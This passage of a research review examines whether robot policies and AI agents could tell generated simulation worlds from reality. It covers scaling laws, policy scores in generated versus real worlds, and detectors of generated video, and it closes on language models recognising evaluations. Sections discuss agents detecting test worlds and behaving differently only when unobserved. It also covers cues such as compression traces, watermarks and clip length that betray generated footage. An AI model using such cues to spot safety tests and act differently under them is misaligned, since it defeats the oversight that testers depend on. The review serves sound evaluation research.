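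In a robotics demonstration that SMARTmania describes, a Gemini model planned a game of draughts and passed each step as a text caption to Genie 4, which generated a humanoid robot playing the game. Testing a robot policy would be more demanding, because the generated robot would have to follow exact motor commands, including bad ones.

Generated worlds for self-driving cars are further along. Waymo (2026) adapted Genie 3 to generate both camera images and lidar, which measures distances with laser light. Its engineers can take a recorded drive and simulate the car following a different route. Reconstructions made by Gaussian splatting break down if the new route strays too far from the recorded one, while the world model can fill in what the cameras never saw. Waymo says longer scenes are harder to compute and to keep stable, and that a more efficient version of the model helps with both.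 Waymo gave no resolution, frame rate or maximum duration, so outsiders can't compare the model with the systems in the table.

### What more computing power improves

A scaling law is a formula that predicts a model's error from its size, its amount of training or the computing power spent on it. Pearce and colleagues published scaling laws for world models in 2024, but only for video games. Besnier, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can 5,500 Hours of Driving Take You?*, studied real driving video. They trained models of eleven sizes, from 1.6 million to 1.1 billion parameters, and measured each model's loss (its average prediction error) on video held back from training. With the amount of training fixed, the results followed

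loss = 0.0595 + 0.1041 × *N*^(−0.2125)

where *N* is the number of parameters in millions. The team then trained a model with 9 billion parameters, eight times larger than any they had used to fit their formulas, and its loss was within 3.6% of the prediction.

Progress of this kind is dependable but requires much larger models. The first number in the formula is a floor that no increase in size can lower, and halving the loss above it takes a model about 26 times as large. Extra training reduces loss faster at first. For a model of fixed size, about 2.6 times as much training halves the loss that training can still remove. *World Models as an Intermediary between Agents and the Real World* (2026) likewise reports that training loss kept falling from 600 million to 8 billion parameters on video of robots and people.

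Even a perfect model would have a loss above zero, because training asks the network to work out a clean video from a noisy version, which has no single right answer. The floor therefore doesn't imply that a detectable flaw will always remain. The loss also doesn't convert directly into a total variation distance, so the formula can't predict when an agent would stop noticing the difference. Besnier and colleagues used clips of only 2.5 seconds, so their law covers textures and short movements, but not whether a street looks the same when the car returns.

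### Inside and outside the training data

Kang, Yue and colleagues (2024), in *How Far is Video Generation from World Model*, tested whether video models learn the laws of physics when they are larger and trained on more data. They used a simple physics engine to make videos of coloured balls moving steadily, colliding or falling. They trained models of up to 310 million parameters on 30,000 to 3 million of these videos, then showed each model three frames of a new video, enough to work out a ball's speed, and let it generate the rest.

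For steadily moving balls with sizes and speeds inside the training range, the average velocity error fell from 0.022 for the smallest model and dataset to 0.012 for the largest. The measuring method alone accounts for 0.010, leaving very little error from the model itself. Outside the range, the largest of these models had an error of 0.427, about 36 times as high. More data did not reliably reduce the error outside the range. As the dataset grew a hundredfold, a medium-sized model's error there fell from 0.433 to 0.328, then rose to 0.358.

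The models seemed to copy the most similar training example instead of applying a rule. A model trained only on fast balls tended to speed up slow ones. A model trained only on red balls and blue squares turned a blue ball into a square as soon as the frames it was given ended. In all 1,400 tests that set colour against shape, the model kept the colour and changed the shape.

More varied training data and a larger model did help with new combinations of familiar objects. In a second experiment, each scene contained four of eight types of object, which makes 70 possible combinations. When a model had trained on 6 combinations, people judged 67% of its videos of unseen ones physically implausible. With 60 training combinations, the figure fell to 10%. For a smaller model trained on the same 60, it was 24%.

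This result is encouraging for ordinary housework, where a robot mostly encounters familiar objects in new arrangements. Hazard tests are more likely to fall outside the training data, because developers can collect plenty of kitchen video but little of it will show events such as a robot setting fire to a curtain.

No one seems to have published a repeat of the experiment with a model as large as Genie 3 or Genie 4. Outsiders would find it hard to run because they would need to know what was missing from the company's training data. A larger model may also do well because its training data covered more situations, without having learned any general law. In June 2026, the survey *World Models* concluded that video models capture regularities such as objects falling but do not enforce physical laws. *A Mechanistic View on Video Generation as World Models* (2026) adds that if a text prompt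 mentions a falling apple, a correct video might show only that the model followed the prompt.

Physics benchmarks measure the remaining errors more directly. *World Models' Last Exam in Physics* (2026) gives eight video models 40 tasks, each with a starting image and a prompt. It measures motion in the generated videos, such as the swing of a pendulum, and checks the measurements against physical criteria. The best model scored 57.76 out of 100 in October 2026. These are the benchmark's first results, so they don't show how fast models are improving.

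An older benchmark, Physics-IQ, instead compares generated videos with recordings of real events. According to *World Models' Last Exam in Physics*, this makes its scores sensitive to the quality of the recordings and to how well the videos line up. A model could also lose points for a physically possible outcome that differs from the recording, even though an agent would have no reason to find it suspicious.

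### Errors that may not shrink smoothly

Texture and short-term motion appear in nearly every frame, so nearly every training example helps improve them. Objects touch in far fewer frames, and tiny differences can decide what happens when they do. Kang and colleagues found that when a ball and a gap differed in size by about a pixel, the model could generate a believable video in which the ball wrongly passed through or got stuck. Halving the error in a ball's position would roughly halve the number of these mistakes, but each remaining mistake would be just as serious for the test.

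Rare events provide little real data for training a simulator or checking its output. Waymo can generate a car's encounter with an elephant or a tornado, and the result may look convincing. But Waymo says such events are almost impossible to record at scale, so it can't compare many generated encounters with real ones.

Video contains no direct record of touch or force. Wang and colleagues' simulator learns only from images and commands, so it can't supply readings to a policy that relies on force sensors. Developers can teach a video model to produce data for another sensor, as Waymo did with lidar. To do the same for touch, they would need recordings that pair camera images with touch readings from a robot's hand.

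Physics engines have the opposite strengths. The engine that made the training videos for Kang and colleagues applies the same equations to fast balls as to slow ones, so it also works at speeds nobody has tried. It can also keep an object's stored position for a simulated year with almost no computation. But more video alone doesn't improve it. A person, or a program that fits the engine to measurements, has to correct the shape, the friction or the equation. Ma and colleagues list contact as a weak point of conventional simulators too.

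The two kinds of simulator therefore tend to fail differently. An engine with slightly wrong friction produces the same small error every time something slides, and an agent can detect it only by averaging many observations. A generative world model may be accurate for a minute and then lose an object, which an agent might recognise immediately. Combining them, as *RoboRender* does, should prevent lost objects, but the engine's errors in simulating contact would remain.

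### What an average score hides

Kang and colleagues also used SSIM to measure picture similarity in their test with unseen combinations of objects. SSIM compares the brightness, contrast and structure of two images and equals 1 when they are identical. As the number of training combinations rose from 6 to 60, SSIM increased only from 0.943 to 0.951, while the share of implausible videos fell from 67% to 10%. Someone who looked only at SSIM would have missed most of the improvement and could miss an equally large decline.

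The driving study contains a similar warning. When Besnier and colleagues cut the training footage from 5,500 hours to 55 but kept the total amount of training the same, the loss of a medium-sized model rose by only about 4%, from 0.0939 to 0.0980. An event that happens once in 100 hours of driving would appear about 55 times in the full collection but would more likely than not be missing from the reduced one. The average loss barely changed because such events make up so little of the video.

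Averaging over frames has the same effect. Suppose every frame of a ten-minute rollout scores 0.95 for quality, except during one second when a cup melts into the table and the score drops to 0.20. The average is still 0.949. A slightly blurred rollout that scores 0.94 throughout would rank lower, even though an agent could attribute the blur to a cheap camera. Consistency measures can also mislead, because a video in which nothing moves is perfectly consistent. Ma and colleagues therefore penalize nearly motionless rollouts.

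Testers who care about the worst moment need to count failures instead. The best model in the study by Kang and colleagues produced implausible videos in 2% of tests, even with combinations of objects it had trained on. At that rate, a chain of 50 independent clips would have a 64% chance of containing at least one implausible clip. An hour-long test has at most a 5% chance of a serious failure only if such failures occur no more than about once in 20 hours of generated video. To confirm this with 95% confidence, testers would have to check nearly 60 hours of video without finding a serious failure.

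## Whether robots score the same in generated worlds as in real ones

Most robotics researchers care about errors in a generated world only if the errors change how a policy scores. To check this, they compare policies' success rates in the generated world with their success rates in a reference environment, which may be the real world or a physics simulator. They usually start each generated rollout from the first camera image of a reference run. A person, a vision-language model or a trained classifier then watches the generated video and decides whether the policy succeeded. Most studies report the correlation between the two sets of success rates, and some also report the average gap.

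The correlation and the gap can give opposite impressions. Suppose a world model scores every policy 15 points too high:

| Policy | Real success | Generated success |
|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | 55% |
| B | 60% | 75% |
| C | 85% | 100% |

The world model ranks the policies perfectly, with a Pearson correlation of exactly 1 and an MMRV of 0, so a developer who only wants to pick the best policy can rely on it. But a safety tester would have no failures of policy C to examine, because C fails in 15% of real runs and never in the generated world.

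A correlation also depends on how much the policies differ. If their real success rates have a standard deviation of *s*, and the world model adds random errors with a standard deviation of *e*, the correlation will be roughly

*r* = *s*/√(*s*² + *e*²)

If a world model's scores have errors of 5 points, their correlation with real scores is 0.97 when the policies differ by 20 points and 0.71 when they differ by 5. Researchers can therefore get a higher correlation from the same world model by including some very weak policies. Developers often have to choose between similar versions of one policy, and the correlation for those would be lower.

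### Simulated and real references

Many of these studies never involve a real robot. LIBERO and RoboTwin, two of the most common references, are physics simulators. Quevedo, Liang and Yang (2025) used LIBERO to check an early version of their system WorldGym in *Evaluating Robot Policies in a World Model*, and Davies, Ma and colleagues (2026) also used LIBERO in *PrimeSim*. *DreamTrue* and the public benchmark WorldArena both compare their results with RoboTwin. *BWM* (2026), which introduces a world model for robot arms, reports WorldArena results and adds a test on a real robot. *RoboWorld* uses RoboArena, a leaderboard based on real robots.

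| Study | Reference | What the researchers compared | Correlation | Average gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quevedo and colleagues | LIBERO simulator | One policy on four groups of tasks | Not given | 24 points |
| WorldArena, in *BWM* | RoboTwin simulator | Five policies in each of six world models | 0.483 to 0.986 | Not given |
| *DreamTrue* | RoboTwin simulator | Four policies on three tasks, in two visual settings | 0.964 | 7.1 points |
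| Davies and colleagues | LIBERO simulator | Eight policies | 0.99 | 2.8 points |
| *RoboWorld* | Real robots | Eight policies | 0.989 | Not given |
| *BWM* | Real robot | One policy on six tasks | 0.908 | 14.7 points |

A simulator is a convenient reference because it records success exactly, starts every run from the same position and costs little to run. Agreement with it shows that a world model can learn from video how an environment behaves. But a world model that imitates a simulator perfectly will also reproduce its errors, such as incorrect friction.

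A world model's close agreement with a simulator guarantees little about its agreement with reality unless the simulator also agrees with reality. Suppose a world model's scores correlate at 0.99 with a simulator's, and the simulator's scores for the same policies correlate at 0.5 with real ones. The correlation between the world model's scores and real ones must lie between 0.37 and 0.62. If the simulator's scores correlate with real ones at 0.924, the average that Li and colleagues reported for SIMPLER, the minimum rises to 0.86.

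Results for Ctrl-World, an earlier world model that appears in several of these studies, show how much test design can matter. Its scores correlate with RoboTwin's at 0.986 in WorldArena and 0.860 in *DreamTrue*. In *BWM*, their correlation with results on a real robot is about 0.19.

The drop can't all be attributed to reality being harder. WorldArena averages each policy's results over 50 tasks, so errors on individual tasks can cancel out. The real-robot test compares how hard six tasks are for a single policy, so those errors remain. The BWM team also adapted Ctrl-World to their own robot, and its original developers might have done this better. Still, a developer who had seen only the 0.986 figure would have been badly misled about the six real tasks.

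Testing only a few policies adds further uncertainty. BWM's correlation in WorldArena was 0.978 across five policies, which by a standard approximation is compatible with a true value anywhere from about 0.70 to almost 1. WorldArena's results therefore don't show whether BWM or Ctrl-World is the better evaluator. Even the lowest correlation in the comparison, 0.483 for a version of Nvidia's Cosmos-Predict 2.5, is compatible with a true value of 0.95.

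### From rough rankings to close scores

Quevedo and colleagues ran one policy on four groups of LIBERO tasks. The world model ranked the groups correctly by difficulty but underestimated success on all of them, for example giving 16% instead of 47% on the longest tasks. The team then made the policy worse by adding three levels of random noise to its actions. The world model again ranked the results correctly but overestimated success, giving 50%, 28% and 12% when the rates in LIBERO were 9%, 6% and 0%.

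The results are less favourable when the two experiments are combined. Averaged over the four groups, the original policy succeeded about 67% of the time in LIBERO and 42% of the time in the world model. The version with the least added noise succeeded 9% of the time in LIBERO and 50% of the time in the world model. The margins of error are wide, but taken at face value, the world model ranked a nearly useless version of the policy above the original.

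In 2026, Davies and colleagues got a much closer match. They took eight versions of one policy, with success rates in LIBERO from 29.3% to 85.0%, and ran each from the same 300 starting positions in LIBERO and in their world model, PrimeSim. The success rates in PrimeSim put all eight versions in the correct order and differed from those in LIBERO by 2.8 points on average and 7.0 at most. The average gap is about what chance would produce between two separate batches of 300 runs in LIBERO. But a perfect copy would have come closer, because the team used the same starting positions in both worlds.

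They also tested a publicly released video model adapted to LIBERO. It reached a correlation of 0.91 but underestimated the three best policies by 12 to 18 points. This error is especially inconvenient for developers, who mostly want to compare their best policies.

*RoboWorld* is the broadest of the tests that compare generated worlds with real ones. It ran eight policies in generated video, starting each 30-second rollout from the opening images of a real RoboArena run. The 4,186 rollouts took about 100 hours on Nvidia H100 chips, including the computing for the policies. At the rate Ma and colleagues cite for physical tests, the same number of real runs would take about 167 hours of human work.

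The correlation of 0.989 depends partly on how the team scored the videos. OpenAI's GPT-4o, a VLM, graded each one from 0 to 5 for task progress. When the team counted only complete successes, the correlation fell to 0.901. Graded scores from Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a correlation of 0.944. The ranking was close but not exact, with a rank correlation of 0.970.

The Veo-based system was also compared with real robots, and it ranked policies better than it predicted their success rates. There is therefore fairly good evidence that generated worlds can rank policies, whether the reference is a simulator or real robots, but much weaker evidence that they can predict real success rates. The smallest gaps in the table come from comparisons with simulators, and the real-robot test in *BWM* has a gap five times as large as PrimeSim's.

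Part of that larger gap is noise, because the BWM team ran the policy only 25 times per task in each world. With so few runs, even a perfect simulator would show an average gap of about 11 points, so BWM's 14.7 points may be close to the best result this test could have measured. The other world models in the same test had gaps of 28 to 42 points, which are too large to be due to chance.

### Imagined successes

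In nearly all of those larger gaps, the policy scored higher in the world model than in reality. It succeeded in 51% of real runs on average, while its average success rate in the three competing world models was between 78% and 93%. When the robot had to push a block off a platform, it succeeded 64% of the time in reality and 100% of the time in all three models. When it had to push a ball into a box, it succeeded 32% of the time in reality and between 80% and 100% of the time in the models.

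The likely cause is that robot training data consists mostly of successful demonstrations, with many examples of grippers closing around objects and few of them missing. When a policy misses, the world model may therefore generate a successful grasp. The BWM team's results support this explanation. Their model, when trained only on successful runs, gave the policy a score of 87%, and the average gap between generated and real scores was 36.7 points. Adding failed runs reduced the gap to 14.7 points and raised the correlation across tasks from about 0.16 to 0.908.

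But failed runs are expensive to collect, and some could damage the robot. *DreamTrue* describes a way to train on failures that never happened:

1. The researchers take a recorded movement and shift its end point, so that the gripper may miss the object.
2. The world model generates several videos of the altered movement.
3. A VLM, trained on human labels of faulty videos, estimates how likely each video is to contain a visible defect, such as an object rising after a missed grasp.
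4. Training shifts the world model towards the videos with fewer defects.

Reviewers who did not know which model had made each video found faulty interactions in 48% of the model's videos before this training and 6% afterwards. The training doesn't require a recording of what would really have happened, because an object that rises without support can be identified as wrong without one.

The researchers then compared their finished model with Ctrl-World on 240 runs from RoboTwin, 144 of which were failures. Human judges saw a success in 26 of Ctrl-World's versions of the failed runs and in 12 of the new model's. The new model's estimates of policies' success rates were also more accurate on average. However, the researchers did not report policy scores for their model without the extra training, so some of this improvement may come from other differences between the two models.

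Matching success rates can also conceal mistakes about individual runs. The new model turned 12 real failures into successes and 11 real successes into failures. Because these errors almost cancel, its overall success rate was only 0.4 percentage points too high, although it got 23 of the 240 runs wrong. This matters little for a leaderboard, but a safety tester who wants to know why a robot dropped a knife needs the model to reproduce that run correctly.

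Training against visible defects could also make a world model harder to tell from reality without making it better at predicting what a robot would do in the real world. The VLM judges only images, and the researchers warn that it may reward an outcome that looks plausible but is physically wrong, especially when part of the scene is hidden.

The judge can also mistake failure for success. In about 100 rollouts that the *RoboWorld* team checked by hand, GPT-4o's scores averaged about one point higher than a person's on a scale of 0 to 5, and it sometimes reported a completed task when the scene had hardly changed. Quevedo and colleagues had found that GPT-4o rarely made this mistake on real and simulated recordings. It may be less reliable on generated video, where objects can change shape or vanish, but the two teams' different scoring scales may also explain some of the difference.

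### Why matching scores say little about detection

These studies show that generated worlds can already save developers time without being indistinguishable from the reference environment. A team can try many versions of a policy in generated video and test only the most promising ones on a physical robot. Davies and colleagues trained a policy entirely inside PrimeSim, and its success rate in LIBERO rose from 61.7% to 73.2%.

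The worlds that produced these scores contain obvious flaws. *RoboWorld* describes objects that disintegrate or turn into unrecognisable shapes after the robot touches them. Such failures are common enough that its scoring scale has separate grades for them, which credit a policy for what it did before the failure. PrimeSim produces images of only 192 by 256 pixels, and its developers do not claim pixel-level realism.

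WorldArena's measurements fit the finding by Ma and colleagues that following the robot's actions matters more than producing attractive images. The version of Cosmos-Predict 2.5 with a correlation of 0.483 scored 45 out of 100 for image quality, while Ctrl-World, with a correlation of 0.986, scored 35. Ctrl-World was better at showing the robot's arm where it would really have been, scoring 48 to Cosmos-Predict's 29.

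The difference between a policy's success rates in real and generated worlds gives a lower bound on the total variation distance (TV) between real and generated rollouts. On the ball-pushing task, the policy succeeded 32% of the time in reality and 80% of the time in Ctrl-World, so the TV was at least about 0.48. An observer who knew only whether each run had succeeded could therefore identify the right world about 74% of the time. Success rates don't give an upper bound, because even a simulator with crude graphics could match every score.

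Recognising a generated world would also not have helped the policies in these studies complete the tasks they were trained to do. In *DreamTrue*, the policies never saw the generated video. The researchers recorded each policy's actions in RoboTwin and replayed them in the world model, so a flaw in the video could not have affected what the policy did.

The training experiment with PrimeSim comes closest to giving a policy such a reason. The policy earned a reward whenever a classifier judged that it had succeeded in the generated world, so it could have gained by exploiting errors in the video. If it had done so, its score should have risen faster in PrimeSim than in LIBERO. The scores rose by 11.8 points in PrimeSim and 11.5 in LIBERO. This is encouraging, but the training lasted only 200 steps. A policy can also exploit errors without recognising that its world is artificial, and vice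 versa.

Success rates might not show that a policy has recognised a generated world. Suppose the policy detects a flaw in 5% of rollouts and acts differently only in those. Its success rate can change by at most 5 percentage points, which is less than the largest error in *PrimeSim*, where the scores agreed best. If it detects flaws mainly in dangerous scenes, that 5% could include every run that matters for safety testing.

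## Whether people and detectors can tell generated video from real

A policy can recognize that a world is generated without this showing in its success rate, so researchers need to test directly whether observers can tell generated video from real. Most such tests come from misinformation research, where people, VLMs and purpose-built detectors judge short clips. Few of the clips come from simulators, but these tests are the closest existing measurements of how well discriminators detect generated video.

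### What people notice

An early test of a learned simulator, reported in *Diffusion Models Are Real-Time Game Engines* (Valevski, Leviathan and colleagues, 2024), used GameNGen, the neural imitation of Doom. Ten raters watched 130 short clips of the simulation side by side with the real game and picked which was real. They chose correctly 58% of the time with 1.6-second clips and 60% with 3.2-second clips, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

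The team then let the simulation run for five to ten minutes before taking three-second clips, to test whether accumulated errors would make it easier to identify. Raters were right in 50% of 150 comparisons, which suggests that the picture had not visibly decayed. With one verdict per comparison, the margin of error would be about 8 points, so the result doesn't show that the later clips were harder to identify than the earlier ones.

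The raters never watched for more than a few seconds at a time. In a choice between two clips, the share of correct answers equals the observer's AUROC, so the raters' 58% corresponds to a sensitivity (d′) of about 0.29. If each additional second provided independent evidence, raters would be right about 89% of the time with one-minute clips. Valevski and colleagues, who knew the simulation's limitations, report that they could often identify the real game after a few seconds of play.

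People do much better against some recent generators. *VideoASMR-Bench* (Wang, Wu et al., 2025) used close-up videos of cutting, tapping and brushing, which people watch for their soothing sights and sounds. Each generator produced its own version of a real video from the first frame and a description. Ten people judged an equal mix of real and generated videos without knowing the proportions. They were right 87.5% of the time on average, and 81.25% against Google's Veo 3.1 Fast.

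The best VLM in the same study, Gemini 3 Pro, averaged 70.6%, and GPT-5 averaged 55.8%. The VLMs received only eight frames from each video, which may explain part of the gap. They also tended to call videos real, and some relied on watermarks. Gemini 2.5 Flash identified over 95% of Sora 2's videos as generated when they carried a watermark, but only 25% after the researchers removed it.

An accuracy of 81.25% implies a total variation distance of at least about 0.62 between the real videos and those from Veo. The Veo videos were therefore distinguishable from real ones, and most VLMs failed on them because of a weakness in the VLMs.

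Videos from newer commercial generators may be harder for people to detect as well. Liang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Defend Against AI-Generated Video Attacks on Real-World Crisis Events?*, built the benchmark RA-Bench from 1,830 real clips of wars, disasters and other public events. Nine generators used the first frames of these clips to produce 16,056 videos. Human reviewers caught 68.6% of the videos from open-source generators but 52.9% of those from commercial ones, and 40.7% of those from Seedance 2.0. These figures aren't directly comparable with the 87.5% in *VideoASMR-Bench*, which also counts verdicts on real videos. The RA-Bench clips also lacked the sound that had helped VLMs identify generated videos in the earlier study.

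### Familiar and unfamiliar generators

A purpose-built detector learns from clips labelled real or generated, and it usually does very well on videos from the generator that made its training clips. *Your One-Stop Solution for AI-Generated Video Detection* (Ma, Xue and colleagues, 2026) tested 33 detectors, 11 of them vision-language models, on videos from 31 generators. The other 22 detectors were trained on videos from one generator, Open-Sora, and 20 of them reached an AUROC above 0.99 on new videos from it. On eleven other generators, most of them commercial, the median detector's AUROC was about 0.66, with results ranging from 0.52, barely better than guessing, to 0.94.

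Training rewards a detector for using any difference that separates real videos from generated ones, and that difference may be a peculiarity of one generator. *Beyond Generator-Specific Shortcuts* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined the internal activity of a detector trained on ten generators. With only five examples from each generator, a simple classifier could use this activity to identify which generator made a clip 73.9% of the time, compared with 10% by chance. The detector had evidently learned a lot about those particular generators.

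Detectors sometimes rely on cues outside the images, such as a clip's length. Liang and colleagues found that Skyra, a vision-language model trained for detection, caught 34% of one generator's clips when their lengths varied and 96% when all of them lasted about five seconds. In Skyra's training data, a length of exactly five seconds was correlated with whether a clip was labeled real or generated. When the researchers gave Skyra the same frames with frame numbers instead of timestamps, its average accuracy on RA-Bench fell from 68.5% to 54.4%.

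Ma, Xue and colleagues trained three detectors on one generator at a time, then tested them on the others. Accuracy tended to fall as video quality rose, but not reliably, and which generators were easy to detect varied by detector. After training on Open-Sora, for example, I3D had an AUROC of 0.65 on videos from Wan 2.1, the highest-ranked generator, but 0.47 on videos from AnimateDiff, which is older and ranked lower. A generator can therefore be hard to detect because it differs from the one a detector was trained on, even if its videos look worse.

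In *Preserving Forgery Artifacts*, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) report one of the most favourable results for detectors. They trained a detector on 140,000 videos, half real and half from 15 generators, keeping frames close to their original resolution. It reached an average AUROC of 0.976 on a test set covering mostly older generators. On the team's own set of realistic videos from six newer generators, its accuracy was 83.2%, which is well above chance but still wrong about one time in six.

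RA-Bench gives the least favourable results. Seven conventional detectors that had scored AUROCs of 0.68 to 0.99 in earlier tests averaged 0.44 to 0.57 on RA-Bench, depending on the generator. At a threshold that flagged 5% of real clips, they caught on average 2.8% to 7.5% of generated ones, close to the 5% that random flagging would catch. The best VLM, Gemini 3.1 Pro, was about 63% accurate. Liang and colleagues concluded that current methods cannot reliably detect realistic generated video.

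Unfamiliar generators may not fully explain the lower scores. Six of the seven earlier scores came from the benchmark by Ma, Xue and colleagues, which already tested the detectors on a generator absent from their training data. That generator was from the LTX family, which is also in RA-Bench, yet the UnivFD detector's AUROC on LTX videos fell from 0.90 to 0.51. The two benchmarks also use different real videos, and each generated clip in RA-Bench continues from a frame of the real clip it is compared with, which removes many accidental differences in subject and style.

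Liang and colleagues separately tested how real frames affect detection, using the generator Wan 2.2. Vision-language models trained for detection caught 70.5% of the clips generated from text alone, 42.7% of those generated from text and a real first frame, and 28.3% of those generated with real first and last frames. This matters for robot tests because a generative world model usually starts from a real image too.

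Researchers can also train detectors to rely less on the peculiarities of individual generators. Zhou and colleagues developed a method called FORGE, which repeats four steps:

1. Find the parts of the detector's internal representation that reveal which generator made a clip.
2. Select those that contribute little to deciding whether the clip is real.
3. Disturb the selected parts.
4. Train the detector to give the right verdict both with and without the disturbance.

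All eight detectors compared with FORGE caught fewer generated videos when tested on sources held out of training, and their accuracy fell by 9 to 20 percentage points. FORGE's accuracy fell by 5.3 points, to 93.9%, but it was only 75% on Sora 2. Some of the held-out generators were related to generators in the training set, and without those, FORGE's accuracy was 91.9%. All the real videos came from one collection, so the test did not measure FORGE's accuracy on unfamiliar real footage.

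| Study | Measure | Familiar generators or earlier tests | New generators or tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ma, Xue and colleagues | Median AUROC of 22 detectors | 1.00 | 0.66 |
| Li, Jiang and colleagues | Accuracy of their detector | 96.6% | 83.2% |
| Liang and colleagues | Average AUROC of seven detectors | 0.84 | 0.51 |
| Zhou and colleagues | Accuracy of FORGE | 99.2% | 93.9% |

The optimistic and pessimistic headlines are compatible because detectors do very well when trained on labelled videos from the generator they face, or a similar one, and often much worse otherwise. A new generator is therefore harder to detect at first, but that may last only until someone trains a detector on its videos, much as a newly trained discriminator detects the output of a frozen generator in a GAN. These studies don't establish whether such training would also work against the newest commercial generators,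 because the near-perfect scores were for detectors trained and tested on Open-Sora and other generators that are no longer the most realistic.

### Traces too fine to see

A generated video can look flawless to a person and still differ statistically from camera footage. One reason is compression. The image model that GameNGen is built on compresses each block of 8 by 8 pixels, which contains 192 colour values, into four numbers. A decoder then fills in the lost detail from what it has learned about images in general. At first this visibly damaged small details of the game, so Valevski and colleagues retrained the decoder to reduce the damage.

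Developers correct visible flaws in the next version, but they have less reason to correct a deviation that no viewer can see, and such a small deviation may barely affect the prediction error that training reduces. The decoder processes every part of every frame, so the same deviation can recur thousands of times. A frame of 1280 by 720 pixels contains 14,400 blocks of 8 by 8. If each block were off by a twentieth of its normal variation, and the blocks were independent, a single frame would give a d′ of 6, enough to separate generated frames from real ones almost perfectly. Neighbouring blocks are not independent, so the true figure would be lower. Still, software can add up such differences across a frame far better than a person can.

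Li and colleagues, who built the high-resolution detector, measured how much detectors depend on fine detail by training versions of theirs on frames prepared in different ways. On the recent, realistic videos, accuracy was 83.2% with frames of up to 720 by 720 pixels, 73.7% when they shrank every frame to 224 by 224, and 62.6% when they cropped frames to that size instead. On an older test set, the same changes lowered accuracy only from 96.6% to 93.5%. The older videos had less resolution to lose, but the result also fits the idea that the remaining signs of generation in newer videos are finer.

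Compression removes some of this evidence. Video formats such as H.264 save space by discarding detail that viewers are unlikely to miss, and that detail may include traces of the generator. Compression also leaves its own marks, so if only the generated videos are compressed, a detector can learn to recognise the compression instead of the generator. Ma, Xue and colleagues, and Liang and colleagues, therefore encoded real and generated videos in the same format.

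Moderate compression makes detectors only slightly worse. Zhou and colleagues compressed videos from five held-out sources at three increasing strengths, and FORGE's average AUROC fell from 0.901 to 0.891 to 0.877. Li, Jiang and colleagues likewise found that their detector remained accurate under moderate compression, but it did worse when they severely shrank or cropped the frames.

Combined changes to a video can hurt detection much more. Liang and colleagues simulated what happens to a video as people share it on social media. VLMs trained for detection caught 46.0% of generated clips before these changes and 1.4% after. The models may have become more inclined to call everything real, so the drop doesn't prove that sharing erased nearly all the evidence. That inclination can have a large effect. GPT-5.5 caught fewer than 5% of the generated clips in the original RA-Bench, but when the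 researchers asked for ratings instead of yes-or-no verdicts, the ratings separated generated clips from real ones better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.62.

Testers could exploit these losses by degrading a robot's real and simulated camera feeds in the same way. Many robot policies already shrink their camera images, which probably removes some traces of generation. But the detector given only small frames was still right 73.7% of the time, so shrinking alone would not make generated video indistinguishable from real video.

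### Where an embodied agent stands

An embodied agent usually has far more time than the observers in these studies. The GameNGen raters watched clips of about three seconds, and most of the detectors were given eight frames. When Li, Jiang and colleagues went from two frames to eight, taken half a second apart, accuracy on the recent videos rose from 71.2% to 81.2%. A robot receives thousands of frames during a job, though many of them contain the same evidence.

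The agent can also choose what to look at, as a player can. That may be one reason the GameNGen team could identify their simulation so quickly when they played it, though they also already knew its weaknesses.

But the agent rarely has labelled examples from the simulator used to test it. Without them, a detector can find a real difference between real and generated video but misread its direction. On Wan 2.2's text-only clips in RA-Bench, a detector called CNNSpot had an AUROC of 0.16 because it usually rated real clips as more likely to be generated than the generated ones. Reversing its verdicts would have raised the AUROC to 0.84, but an agent would have needed some labelled clips to know that they should be reversed.

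Second, a detector can rank clips almost perfectly and still use the wrong threshold to classify them. In tests by Li, Jiang and colleagues, the detector WaveRep had an average precision of 99.1% on videos from the generator Seaweed, where 100% would mean that every generated video ranked above every real one. Its accuracy on the same videos was only 59.5%, because its usual threshold did not suit them. An agent in an unfamiliar simulator could make either mistake.

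Agents can get labels indirectly. A policy trained and tested in the same generated world may already have learned that world's peculiarities, as the block-pushing policies studied by Wei and colleagues had learned those of their training simulator. The VLMs that recognised Sora 2's watermark were not told to look for it, so they had apparently learned its meaning from ordinary training data. Testers who want to benefit from detectors' weakness on new generators have a reason to keep the test generator and its videos out of training data.

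An agent's vision system may also contain information that helps tell generated video from real, even if nobody trained it for that task. Li, Jiang and colleagues built their detector on the vision part of Qwen2.5-VL, a general-purpose VLM. When they left that part unchanged and trained only a small classifier on top of it, accuracy on the recent videos was 70.6%, compared with 81.2% when they retrained the whole system at the same resolution. Robot policies built on VLMs may contain similar information, but the classifier needed a large set of labelled videos to learn to use it.

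None of these clips responded to a viewer's actions. A generator that makes a clip from a prompt can produce any future that it renders well, but a world model has to follow the user's actions, so a generator whose clips fool people might fail quickly as a simulator. GameNGen did generate its frames in response to actions, but its raters only watched the results.

A world model for one robot in one workspace also has an easier task than a general video generator because, like GameNGen, it has to imitate far fewer things. The results for cookery and crisis videos could therefore overstate how easily an observer would recognise video from a specialised robot simulator as generated.

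The detectors are specialised tools too, and these tests included no robot policies. A policy might not use the evidence a detector relies on, and an agent might find evidence over a day that a detector misses in eight frames.

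## How well language models recognise tests as they grow more capable

Researchers have measured whether language models become better at recognising tests as they grow more capable. Tests of video detectors can't show this for agents, because the detectors are specialised tools. The language models studied include software agents, which do jobs by running programs or browsing the web. Nearly everything such an agent observes reaches it as text, so researchers can record a whole test and a whole real job in the same form and show both to many models of different sizes and ages.

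### Three ways to measure recognition

The most direct way to test whether a model recognises evaluations is to ask it. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, collected 746 transcripts of chats and coding sessions, 413 from tests and 333 from real use. They showed a model each transcript and asked it up to five questions about where the transcript came from. Each transcript's score was the share of answers that indicated "evaluation" rather than "deployment". The AUROC of these scores measures how well the model separates tests from real use.

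A model that can't recognise a test when asked is unlikely to do so while working on a task, so the team treats performance when asked as an upper limit on spontaneous recognition. This limit depends on the questions. One fixed set understated some models' ability by up to 0.08 AUROC, so the team searched a pool of 20 questions for the best combination for each model. The method also assumes that models answer honestly, which no one has yet tested. Asking about tests may itself make a model more suspicious. This wouldn't affect AUROC if it raised every conversation's score equally, because AUROC depends only on the ranking, but it would distort the result if it mostly affected ambiguous real conversations.

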